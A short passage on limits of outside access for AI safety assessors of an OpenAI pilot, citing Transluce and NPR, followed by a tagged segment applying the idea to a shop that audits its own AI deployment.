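Transluce says the pilot does not provide employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant. The right to publish refusals is still valuable, because it lets readers tell which areas assessors examined and found sound and which they never saw.

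These assessments can help the shop decide how far to trust a developer's published results. They don't cover the shop's refund policy, prompt or customers, so it still needs its own audits. It could ask an outsider, perhaps an accountant or another retailer, to run them, and give that person the right to disclose which records the shop withheld.
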